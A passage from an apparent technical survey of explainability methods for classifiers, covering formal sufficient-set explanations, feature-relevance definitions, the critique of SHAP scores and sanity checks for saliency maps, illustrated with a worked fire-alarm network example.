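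Ranges can also weaken the guarantee by letting the model's confidence drop. With x1 and x3 at 0.5, f can be as low as 0.5, barely enough for an alarm, although it is 1 at the instance. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) adds a minimum confidence to the guarantee. Requiring f to be at least 0.8, for example, shrinks both ranges to [0.8, 1]. Sets of fixed values have the same problem, because the free features can lower the confidence without changing the class. In tests on boosted trees, ordinary sufficient sets often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in the explained case, and raising the guarantee took only a few more features. The tests did not include neural networks.

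### Regions that are not boxes

Ranges for separate features always form a box. The alarm sounds exactly when x3 ≥ 0.5 and x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5, and the second condition cuts off a corner, so the inputs that set off the alarm don't form a box. If all inputs are equally likely, the box with x1 and x3 in [0.5, 1] contains only 57 percent of the inputs that set off the alarm.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* allows an explanation to be any condition that guarantees the class, including one that links several features. The method starts from a solver's proof that the instance can't have a different class. Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a more general condition that still rules out every other class. The table compares this with the other two kinds of explanation on the heart attack network, which has 13 inputs and 50 hidden units.

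| Explanation | Features not tied to one value | Solver calls | Seconds | Inequalities or equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient set | 38% | 13 | 0.08 | 8 |
| Ranges | 79% | 40 | 0.53 | 9 |
| Interpolation | 100% | 1 | 0.04 | 51 |

The test limited the number of attempts to widen each range, so the boxes may be smaller than they could have been. In most cases neither region contained the other.

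The more general conditions are harder to read. Removing redundant inequalities cut their average number from 51 to about 4 in one version, but this took 17 seconds instead of 0.04. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units, interpolation took about 10 seconds and usually returned 209 inequalities. Simplifying these exceeded the two-hour limit for 50 images. The running time hardly grew with the number of pixels, but it grew faster with the number of layers than the running time of VeriX, a program that computes minimal sufficient sets.

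### How large a network can be

Exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so the time for a single call can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The greedy algorithm makes one call per feature. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the cost by asking most of the questions about a smaller network:

1. Merge units that behave alike, such as sigmoid units that all output nearly 1, and replace them with limits that cover their possible values. The smaller network then returns a range for each class that contains the original network's output.
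2. Free a feature and check the smaller network. If the predicted class's lowest score is still above every other class's highest score, the feature can stay free in the original network too.
3. Otherwise, take an input that seems to change the class and run the original network on it. If the class really changes, fix the feature.
4. If it doesn't, the merging was too coarse. Split some of the merged units and check again.

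In the worst case, the splitting continues until the original network is restored, so the method ends with the same set as the ordinary greedy algorithm. Bassan and colleagues tested it on a digit network with seven hidden layers of 200 units and on two convolutional networks, one for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and one for traffic signs. The table gives the average time per image, and its last column shows how often the set returned by Anchors, a popular sampling-based method, was sufficient.

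| Images | Original network only | With merging | Anchors sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 208 s | 122 s | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 3% |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 17% |

Merging cuts the running time by up to 56 percent, but finding a set of features for a traffic sign image still takes almost three hours. Anchors takes about a second, but its sets usually fail the check that they are enough to fix the decision.

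All these guarantees apply only to changes within a fixed distance of the image, and that distance can determine which features appear in the set. If every input of the alarm may move by at most 0.5 from (1, 1, 1, 1), the alarm always sounds and the empty set is sufficient. With a limit between 0.5 and 0.75, x3 alone is sufficient, because the two detectors together can't fall below 0.5. The set needs a detector only when the limit is above 0.75. A short list of pixels may therefore be due only to a small limit, so users should report the limit with the set.

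Another option is to train a network that is easier to verify. An additive network is a sum of small networks that each see only one feature. Finding its smallest sufficient set, not just a minimal one, takes a number of verifier calls proportional to the number of features. But an additive network can't represent the alarm, where the effect of a detector depends on the dial. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove that if each small network can see a few features, even a small, fixed number, finding the smallest sufficient set is as hard in the worst case as for an unrestricted network and can take exponentially many verifier calls.

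They get around this in two ways. The first limits the overlap between parts so that the features fall into small groups and each part depends on features from only one group. The verifier can then handle each group separately, and the method still finds the smallest set. The second lets a free feature take a different value in each part. Suppose that changing x from 0 to 1 moves one part's output from −2 to 3 and another's from 3 to −2. The real sum is 1 for both values, but the test allows a sum of −4, because x can be 0 in the first part and 1 in the second. This test is stricter than necessary, so it can require extra features, but any set that passes it is sufficient.

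Refaeli and colleagues tested both on nine tabular datasets, using networks whose parts each took at most two features as input and changes of at most 0.1. With separate groups, the sets were smaller on average than the greedy algorithm's on all nine datasets. On German credit data, they contained 31 percent of the features and took 216 seconds to find, while the better of two greedy versions kept 55 percent and took 1,620 seconds. With private copies, the sets were smallest on only four datasets, but the method was fastest on eight. The credit data results show how much larger a minimal set can be than the smallest one. The results don't apply to existing networks, which would have to be retrained in this form.

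### Settling for a high probability

A guarantee without exceptions can force a set to include features that matter only in rare cases. The probabilistic version requires only that the class stay the same with probability at least δ when the free features take random values:

Pr(κ(x) = c, given xi = vi for all i in S) ≥ δ.

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) describes this as trading precision for a smaller explanation. If the alarm's free features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, x3 = 1 alone keeps the alarm on with probability 0.875, so with δ = 0.85 the detectors drop out of the explanation. This result depends on how the free features are distributed. If each detector independently reads 1 in only 1 percent of cases and 0 otherwise, {x3} keeps the alarm on with probability 0.02.

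In 2019 Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues expressed a similar trade-off in terms of rate-distortion theory, which studies how much of a signal a compressed copy must keep. Here the rate is the number of fixed features, and the distortion is the expected squared change in the output:

D(S) = E[(f(v) − f(v_S, X_R))²],

where X_R stands for random values of the free features. The task is to find the smallest S with a distortion below some limit. For the alarm with evenly spread inputs, the distortion is 0.37 with nothing fixed, 0.083 with x3 fixed, and 0 with x3 and one detector fixed. A user who accepts a distortion of 0.1 needs only x3. For images, the search gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1 instead of fixing or freeing it, and minimises the distortion plus a charge for the total weight. The weights then serve as a heatmap. Like the optimised masks described earlier, this gives no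 guarantee that the result is the best one.

The relaxation makes the search harder in theory. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen and colleagues, 2021) proves that deciding whether a small enough set exists is complete for the class NP^PP. Roughly, there are exponentially many sets to search, and checking even one of them exactly is a hard counting problem. The paper also proves that no fast algorithm can come reasonably close to the smallest size unless P = NP. Checking a single set approximately is easy, since the 738 random samples from the stability test would give its probability to within 0.05.

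The greedy algorithm also loses its guarantee, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. At (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1), fixing x3 alone keeps the alarm on with probability 0.875, but fixing x3 and one detector lowers this to 0.8, since 0.3 is a low reading. With δ = 0.85, the greedy algorithm can't remove any single feature from {x1, x2, x3}, so it returns all three even though x3 alone is enough. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) accepts sets like this one, from which no single feature can be removed.

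### Turning sets into scores

*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) turns the sets into numbers by counting. A feature's score is the share of all minimal sufficient sets that contain it:

ffa(i) = (number of minimal sufficient sets containing i) / (number of minimal sufficient sets).

For the alarm at (1, 1, 1, 1), the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). A weighted version divides one point equally among the members of each set and averages over the sets, which gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0). These scores add up to 1, as the Shapley values (1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0) do. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* points out that the two versions match the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices, which political scientists use to measure voters' power.

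*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls the count an "unbiased" measure of influence, which is too generous. With the panic button x5 added, the sufficient sets are {x5}, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, so the button scores 1/3 and the dial 2/3, although the button, unlike the dial, can guarantee the alarm by itself. Installing eight more detectors lowers the button's score to 1/11, even though the button works as before. The weighted version scores the button and the dial equally in the first case, but it also gives the button only 1/11 in the second.

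Exact counts also require a complete list of the sets, which can be exponentially long. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) therefore estimates the scores from a partial list, so a user can stop at any time.

### Large sets, impossible inputs and too many answers

Many sufficient sets are too long to read. When Bassan and colleagues stopped their method after 100 seconds, it still needed 204 of a digit image's 784 pixels on average, and the ordinary greedy algorithm needed 409. The German credit results show that some of this length comes from the algorithm, and searching for the smallest set can remove it. A tighter distance limit or a lower δ also shortens the list but weakens the guarantee. If even the smallest set is long, the decision depends on many features, and a shorter explanation would have to leave some of them out.

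The second objection is that the guarantee covers inputs that can't occur. A verifier may keep a feature in the set only because the decision could otherwise change for a patient who is both male and pregnant. Earlier work therefore restricts the check to inputs that satisfy known constraints, which can make the sets smaller. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that this creates a new problem. Suppose the alarm's inputs are all 0 or 1, and the thermometer x4 can read 1 only when the dial x3 is on. Then {x1, x4} is also a minimal sufficient set, because x4 = 1 implies x3 = 1. The unconnected thermometer now appears in an explanation, much as it received credit from conditional Shapley values.

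To solve this, Cooper and Amgoud compare the possible inputs that each explanation covers and discard an explanation if another one covers all the same inputs and more. Here {x1, x3} also covers the cases where the dial is on and the thermometer reads 0, so they discard {x1, x4}. If x3 and x4 were always equal, the two sets would cover the same inputs and this rule would keep both.

The rule also helps with the third objection, that one prediction can have a huge number of minimal sufficient sets. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the classifier uses only the last feature, but a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least about half of the others are 1. With 20 other features and a threshold of 10, an instance of all ones has 184,757 minimal sufficient sets. Comparing their coverage eliminates all of them except the set consisting of the last feature alone.

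These checks take more computation than ordinary ones. Cooper and Amgoud reduce the computation by checking only a sample of possible inputs, but explanations of different predictions may then contradict one another. The checks also require someone to write down the constraints. That is practical for a medical record with known rules, but nobody has a list of rules that separates real photographs from impossible ones. For images, a limit on the distance from the instance is a rough substitute.

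## Telling strong, weak and null relevance apart

Researchers in at least three fields grade features as strong, weak or null, but they define the grades differently. In feature selection, the grade depends on what information the feature adds about a label. For the range scores of Adam and Likas, it depends on how narrow the active range is. In logic-based explanation, it depends on which minimal sufficient sets contain the feature. The smoke detector x1 can be strong by the first definition, null by the second and weak by the third.

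### Information about a label

John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) studied how to choose features for training a classifier. In *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, they tested four existing definitions of relevance on an example with five binary features. The label is 1 when X1 and X2 differ. X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X5 is always the opposite of X3. X1 is therefore indispensable, X2 and X4 can replace each other, and X3 and X5 are useless. One definition classified every feature as relevant, and another classified none as relevant. The other two classified only X1 as relevant, which put X2 and X4 in the same category as the useless features.

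John and colleagues concluded that relevance needs two degrees. Let Y be the label and let S contain all features except Xi.

- Xi is strongly relevant if P(Y | Xi, S) differs from P(Y | S) for some values, so that dropping Xi loses information.
- Xi is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant, but P(Y | Xi, S′) differs from P(Y | S′) for some subset S′ of the other features.
- Otherwise, Xi is irrelevant.

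This makes X1 strongly relevant, X2 and X4 weakly relevant, and X3 and X5 irrelevant. The definition has to consider subsets because X2 gives information about the label only together with X1. Suppressor variables, which a later section covers, are similar. One-hot encoding also produces weak relevance. If four inputs encode a category, any three of them determine the fourth, so none is strongly relevant even if the category determines the label.

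These grades describe a dataset, so they can change when the data change. In the fire alarm example, the label is the alarm's class and each input is 0 or 1. If the inputs are independent, x1 is strongly relevant, because it determines the class whenever x2 is 0 and the dial x3 is 1. If the two detectors, x1 and x2, always agree, both are only weakly relevant. If the thermometer x4 always equals x3, it becomes weakly relevant too, although the network does not use it.

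### Relevance intervals

A trained linear model doesn't show which of its features are replaceable. If two features carry the same information, training may put all the weight on one of them or divide it between them. Pfannschmidt, Göpfert and colleagues (2019), in *FRI*, therefore look at every linear model that performs about equally well:

1. Train a linear classifier with a penalty on the total size of its weights, and record its total weight and its total error.
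2. Consider all linear classifiers that have at most the same error and, within a small tolerance, at most the same total weight.
3. For each feature, find the smallest and the largest absolute weight that it has in any of these classifiers.

Step 3 takes polynomial time because it reduces to linear programs. The two numbers are the lower and upper limits of the feature's relevance interval. If the lower limit is above zero, every good model uses the feature, so it is strongly relevant. If only the upper limit is above zero, the feature is weakly relevant. If both are zero, it is irrelevant.

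Suppose the two detectors always agree, and a good linear model of the alarm needs a total weight of 1 on the detectors and a weight of 1 on the dial. The intervals are then [0, 1] for each detector, [1, 1] for the dial and [0, 0] for the thermometer. A user can also fix one weight and recompute the other intervals. Fixing the weight of x1 at 0 narrows the interval of x2 to [1, 1], which shows that x2 is the substitute for x1.

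On real data, even a feature that is pure noise gets an upper limit above zero, because the permitted error allows the model to give it some weight. Pfannschmidt and colleagues estimate this effect by shuffling feature values, which destroys any connection with the label, and computing the upper limits for the shuffled copies. A real feature counts as relevant only if its upper limit lies outside the range expected from at least 50 such copies.

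*Feature Relevance Bounds for Ordinal Regression* (Pfannschmidt, Jakob and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on simulated data for predicting ordered classes. The tests scored how well it found all the relevant features, with 1 being perfect. With one strong and 20 weak features, the intervals scored 1.00, while lasso, a common method that favours models with few nonzero weights, scored 0.26. With six strong features, six irrelevant ones and no weak ones, the intervals scored 0.87 and lasso 0.88. The method is therefore most useful when features can replace each other.

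Relevance intervals describe how good models could use a feature, which can differ from how a particular model treats a particular case. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2017) computed them in *Analyzing Feature Relevance for Linear Reject Option SVM using Relevance Intervals* for classifiers that may decline to classify a case. Models with the same loss mostly agreed on the class but differed strongly on which cases they declined.

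### Necessary, relevant and irrelevant features

The logical definitions apply to one network and one instance. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature necessary if every minimal sufficient set contains it, relevant if at least one does, and irrelevant if none does. Features that are relevant but not necessary correspond to weak relevance.

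The table applies the definitions to the alarm. The first two rows describe datasets of on-off inputs, and the others describe the instance (1, 1, 1, 1). The results for x2 are the same as for x1.

| Method | x1 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selection, independent inputs | Strong | Strong | Irrelevant |
| Feature selection, detectors always agree | Weak | Strong | Irrelevant |
| Gradient, occlusion, contextual importance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
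| Active range, required output [0.5, 1] | 0 (null) | 0.5 | 0 (null) |
| Minimal sufficient sets | Relevant, not necessary | Necessary | Irrelevant |
| Shapley values, baseline of zero | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |

Among the methods for single predictions, only minimal sufficient sets separate the detectors from the thermometer by definition. Shapley values separate them by size in this example, but no fixed threshold would work in general. With ten active detectors instead of two, each detector's Shapley value would be 1/110, or about 0.009, which many users would treat as zero.

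Necessity is much easier to check than relevance. To find out whether a feature is necessary, a verifier fixes all the other features and checks once whether the class can change. Relevance can require checking many sets, and each check is hard for a neural network. Checking a single set is easy for classifiers like the alarm, whose class can only move up as features increase, but Huang and colleagues prove that deciding relevance is NP-hard even for these classifiers.

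### What varying one feature can prove

Contextual importance and the active range both come from a sweep, which varies one feature over its whole range while the others keep their values from the instance. A sweep of feature i can change the class exactly when i is necessary. The proof, adapted from Huang and colleagues, has two parts:

- Suppose the sweep never changes the class. Then the set of all the other features is sufficient, because i is the only feature left free. Dropping features from this set until no more can go leaves a minimal sufficient set without i, so i is not necessary.
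- Suppose i is not necessary. Then some minimal sufficient set does not contain i. During the sweep, every feature in that set keeps its value, so the class can't change.

A sweep can therefore identify strong features, but it gives the same null result for replaceable features and useless ones. It can even give a null result for every feature. Huang and colleagues describe a classifier that returns 1 when at least two of three on-off features are 1. If all three are 1, any two of them form a minimal sufficient set, so no single feature is necessary. Every sweep then gives a null result, although the class depends on all three features.

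The equivalence holds only if the sweep and the sufficiency check allow the same inputs. In the earlier example, sweeping the dial from 0.6 to 1 gives a null result, although the dial is necessary over its full range.

The required output must also match the decision region, which is [0.5, 1] for the alarm. At (1, 0.7, 1, 1), lowering x1 to 0 reduces f from 1 to 0.7. With a required output of [0.8, 1], the active range of x1 is [0.1, 1], so its range score is 0.1. But x1 is not necessary, because x2 and x3 alone guarantee the alarm. With the decision region as the required output, x1 correctly scores 0. Even then, if the class changes only at isolated values of a necessary feature, its range score is 0, because isolated values have no length.

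### A decisive feature with a SHAP score of zero

Since 2023, Marques-Silva, Huang and colleagues have argued that SHAP scores can be seriously misleading. One of their examples needs only two on-off inputs. The output is 1 whenever x1 = 1, 4 at (0, 0) and 0 at (0, 1). A network with two ReLUs can compute it:

output = ReLU(x1) + 4 × ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

At (1, 1) the output is 1. Fixing x1 guarantees this output whatever x2 is, while fixing x2 does not, so x1 is necessary and x2 is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the expected outputs are:

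| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

If x1 becomes known first, the expected output falls by 0.5. If x1 becomes known after x2, it rises by 0.5. The SHAP score of x1 is the average of these changes, which is 0. For x2, the change is −1 if it becomes known first and 0 if it becomes known after x1, so its score is −0.5. SHAP therefore attributes the entire change in expected output to x2, which is irrelevant, and none of it to x1, which determines the output.

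The example above belongs to a family in *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) whose output is 1 − 6α at (0, 0), 1 + 2α at (0, 1), and 1 otherwise. The example has α = −0.5. The SHAP score of x1 is always 0 and that of x2 is always α, so the irrelevant feature's score can be arbitrarily large.

These are exact scores, so more sampling would not help. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) stresses this point, because most earlier criticism of SHAP could be blamed on the software that estimates the scores. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists four kinds of failure:

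- An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score.
- An irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one.
- A relevant feature has a score of zero.
- A relevant feature has a score of zero while an irrelevant one does not.

The two-input network shows all four.

### The critics' case and the reply

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges the possible objections that the early examples might be rare and that they treated class labels as numbers. Treating labels as numbers can change the scores a lot. If 0, 1 and 4 were the names of three classes, it would make more sense to explain whether the class is "1". The output would then be 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and x1 would score 0.5 and x2 0.

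The critics responded with models whose outputs are real numbers. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) includes one that is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that its output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Again, the decisive feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one has a nonzero score, so the problem doesn't depend on numbered classes or sudden jumps in the output.

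The objection that such cases are rare is harder to dismiss. Marques-Silva and colleagues explain that they choose the outputs in uninteresting parts of the input space to force the scores they want. This method produces infinitely many examples but doesn't show how often a trained network behaves this way.

Much of the dispute depends on the word "misleading". Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading whenever they break the rule that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. One could object that SHAP was never meant to follow this rule. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) respond to the objection that Shapley values and feature relevance can't be compared. They argue that irrelevant features never appear in a minimal adversarial example, which is an altered input that gets a different class without any unnecessary changes. For example,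 changing the output at (1, 1) never requires changing x2.

The best defence of SHAP relies on the efficiency axiom, which *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) calls local accuracy. Under this axiom, the scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output, which is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 in the two-input network. The value x2 = 1 rules out the output of 4, which is a good reason for the expected output to fall.

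The alarm example shows why someone might want a nonzero score for an irrelevant feature. Suppose each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and consider the instance (1, 0, 1, 1), where the second detector is silent. The only minimal sufficient set is {x1, x3}, so x2 is irrelevant. Its SHAP score is −1/12, because a silent detector makes an alarm less likely than average. Setting this score to zero would remove information needed by someone who wants to know which readings counted against the alarm.

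SHAP values and sufficient sets therefore describe different things, but this doesn't justify every common reading of SHAP. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, take a Shapley value of zero to mean that a feature makes no contribution, and many users probably do the same. In the two-input network, this reading is wrong even for what SHAP measures, because knowing x1 changes the expected output in both orders and the two changes cancel.

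Létoffé and colleagues say researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. The examples support this for publications that used a low score to claim that a feature could not affect a decision, but not for those that used the scores only to explain departures from an average.

### Corrected scores

The critics keep the Shapley formula but change the value function so that v(S) is 1 if the set S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. A feature gets credit only when adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so an irrelevant feature always scores zero and a relevant one always scores more than zero. In the two-input network, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0.

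For the alarm at (1, 1, 1, 1), the corrected scores are (1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0), the same as the ordinary Shapley values with a baseline of zero. They match because zeros are the worst values for keeping the alarm on. If fixing a set of features keeps the alarm on when all the others are zero, it also keeps the alarm on when the others take any other values.

The corrected scores rank the panic button (7/12) above the dial (1/4), whereas counting minimal sufficient sets does not. Adding eight more detectors lowers the button's score only to 0.51, instead of to 1/11.

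Computing these scores for a neural network is difficult because every evaluation of v requires a sufficiency check. In a July 2026 talk, Marques-Silva (*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*) listed neural networks among the models for which, as of 2022, finding even one minimal sufficient set was hard in practice. The critics' software, nuSHAP, approximates the scores by sampling random feature orders, with a guaranteed limit on the error at a chosen confidence level. It also replaces the verifier with a sample of inputs. A set counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the instance on those features has the same class.

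The second approximation is fast but guarantees nothing about inputs outside the sample. For example, if every patient in the sample has a different social security number, that number alone counts as sufficient. John and colleagues described the same problem in 1994 for an algorithm that searches for the smallest set of features that determines the label.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features ranked by nuSHAP and SHAP, using the same sampled inputs for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.84 for iris flowers, which have four features. For census data with 14 features, it was between 0.31 and 0.37, depending on whether they ranked SHAP scores by signed or absolute value. For a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, it was 0.00. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two methods, but the iris result doesn't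 fit that conclusion, while the digit result does. Low overlap doesn't show which ranking is better, since the two methods measure different things.

In the corrected scores, v gives fixing only the dial the same value as fixing nothing, because it doesn't guarantee the alarm. But fixing the dial does rule out one of the two ways to silence the alarm. A later paper, *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025), gives partial credit for this. In the simplest version, v(S) is the share of minimal changing sets that contain at least one feature from S. The Shapley formula then divides each changing set's share equally among its members. The alarm's changing sets are {x3} and {x1, x2}, so the scores are (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0). Computing these scores still requires a complete list of the minimal changing sets.

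### Checking a near-zero score

A score near zero can come from the estimate, the baseline, a flat part of the function, a substitute feature or real irrelevance. It makes sense to check the cheapest explanations first:

1. **Sampling error.** Repeat the estimate with different random seeds, and look at the individual contributions as well as their average. If 300 random orders produce no nonzero contribution, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than 1 percent of orders would produce one. If the contributions are large but cancel, as in the two-input network, the feature has an effect.

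2. **Baseline.** Check whether the feature's value is the same in the instance and the baseline, since its score must then be zero. If the method averages over several background rows, compute the score for each row separately. In the two-input network, x1 scores −1 against (0, 0) and +1 against (0, 1), and these also cancel in the average.

3. **Saturation.** Explain the margin instead of the probability, which can saturate. Then sweep the feature over its whole range, because a slope describes only nearby values. If the sweep changes the class, the feature is necessary and no further checks are needed.

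4. **Joint removal.** Remove the feature together with possible substitutes, starting with those most correlated with it, and compare the result with removing the substitutes alone. Removing x2 leaves the alarm's output at 1, while removing x1 and x2 lowers it to 0. Removing x3 alone has the same effect as removing x3 and x4, so this comparison gives x4 no credit. Testing one feature in pairs takes only 29 comparisons when there are 30 features. But if the alarm had three active detectors, no pair of detectors would reveal the effect, so larger groups may be needed.

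5. **Sufficiency.** Look for a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when the feature is removed from it. Huang, Cooper and colleagues prove that one such set is enough to make the feature relevant. For x1, the set {x1, x3} works. The verifier has to prove that the whole set is sufficient and then find an actual input that changes the class once the feature is free. An inconclusive second check is not enough.

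The greedy algorithm from the previous section can find such a set. Its result depends on the order in which it frees features, so it is worth trying several orders, including some that free possible substitutes first.

Proving that a feature is irrelevant is harder, because it must have no effect with any set of the other features. With 15 features, there are 16,384 such sets, which may be practical to check for a small network. In a larger network, a proof is easy only in special cases, such as an input with no connection to the output. Otherwise, one can conclude only that the checks found no effect, and should report which baselines, groups and orders were tried.

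## Testing whether scores match the network

Different methods often give conflicting scores for the same prediction, and the scores alone don't show which match the network. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all accepted that the numbers would differ, since LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales. But they wanted the methods to agree on the top features, their order and the signs of their scores.

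The team then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. For a neural network that predicts a criminal defendant's risk rating from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. For a network that sorts news by topic, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP over superpixels, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad over pixels. Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they resolve such conflicts. In 86 percent of the answers, practitioners gave an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they did not know.

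Krishna and colleagues suggest that each method is more likely to be wrong in its own way when the model is complex. But some disagreement involves no error. On the fire alarm at (1, 1, 1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0, 1, 0) and the Shapley values are (1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0), and both are correct by their own definitions. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods of the same type to differences in how they replace absent features and how they credit interactions. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that even a single method can give conflicting scores when the user changes its settings.

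Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that their scores match the network. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients agreed consistently in the tabular tests, but on many networks they do nearly the same calculation. Researchers have therefore devised tests that compare scores with the network's behaviour. The quickest takes seconds, and the slowest requires training dozens of new networks.

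### Inputs with a known score

If every weight from an input to the first layer is zero, the input can't affect the output, so its score should be zero. The thermometer x4 is one such input. Engineers can add one to most tabular networks without retraining by appending an input with zero weights.

In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) ran this test on small networks that classify handwritten digits. The weights could take only two or three values, including zero, so many pixels had no connection to the hidden layer. Kar and colleagues computed scores with the SHAP library and counted a pixel as relevant if its score was above a threshold δ or below −δ.

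| Samples | Seconds per score | Features wrongly marked relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 | 57.45% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 | 46.34% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 | 36.95% |

On average, 47 percent of the features that SHAP marked as relevant had zero weight. The paper also describes the same percentages as the share of zero-weight features that SHAP marked as relevant. That is a different quantity, so the exact size of the error is uncertain.

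Kar and colleagues blame the fact that SHAP doesn't look inside the network. That can't be the whole reason, because occlusion doesn't look inside either and gives an unconnected input exactly zero. Exact Shapley values do the same if absent features take values from a baseline or from background data. Sampling is the likelier cause, and the choice of estimator matters. An estimator that averages over random feature orders gives x4 zero in every order, so its average is zero however few orders it uses. KernelSHAP fits all the scores together, which can push errors from one feature onto another. Suppose it evaluates only three pairs of subsets of the alarm's features:

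- {x3} and {x1, x2, x4}, which both give an output of 0
- {x1, x3}, which gives 1, and {x2, x4}, which gives 0
- {x2, x3}, which gives 1, and {x1, x4}, which gives 0

The first pair makes the best score for x3 equal to 0.5. The second requires x1 and x3 to sum to 1, and the third requires the same of x2 and x3, so detectors x1 and x2 also get 0.5 each. All the scores must sum to 1, which leaves −0.5 for the unconnected thermometer. With all 14 partial subsets, the thermometer's score returns to 0.

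The digit images have 784 pixels, so if a sample means one evaluation of the network, 10,000 samples are only about 13 per pixel. The errors also fell as the number of samples increased, as expected from sampling noise. The paper doesn't name the estimator or give a value for δ, and if δ is very small, even a tiny error would make a pixel count as "relevant". A better threshold would be based on the scores of the unconnected pixels. For example, a user could set δ so that 99 percent of those scores fall below it, then count the connected pixels that score above it.

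Passing this test shows only that a method doesn't assign relevance to unconnected inputs. The gradient passes, even though it gives zero to both smoke detectors. A program that always returned zero would also pass. A method can also fail by design. Conditional Shapley values fail when x4 carries information about the dial x3, and RISE fails unless the user subtracts the average output.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, describes a related test that shifts the inputs without changing the model's behaviour. In the alarm, one could add 1 to every reading of x3 and change both hidden units to subtract it. The outputs stay the same, so the scores should too. The gradient passes this test, but gradient times input changes the dial's score from 1 to 2. Methods that compare the input with a baseline also pass if the user shifts the baseline too.

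### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed testing whether scores depend on what the network has learned. Their main test has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Repeat this for the layer before, and so on until every weight is random.
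4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

If a heatmap hardly changes when the network's layers are randomized, it can't help anyone find faults in what the network learned. In 2018, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomized. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using any trained network.

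The result for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. A bird's outline remained visible after they scrambled several blocks of layers, and the ranking of absolute scores stayed similar. But the signs became random, so the rank correlation of signed scores dropped to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline, which can put the bird's shape in the map whatever the weights are.

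A second test is to train a new network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when applied to a network trained this way. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the resulting relevance map for a sensible explanation.

Many researchers then used the first test to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against this use, partly because noise gets excellent results. A program that returned new random numbers each time would produce unrelated maps before and after the scrambling, which counts as a strong pass. Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, whose expected value under mild conditions is lowest when the two maps are uncorrelated. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, so they may pass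 partly because of that noise.

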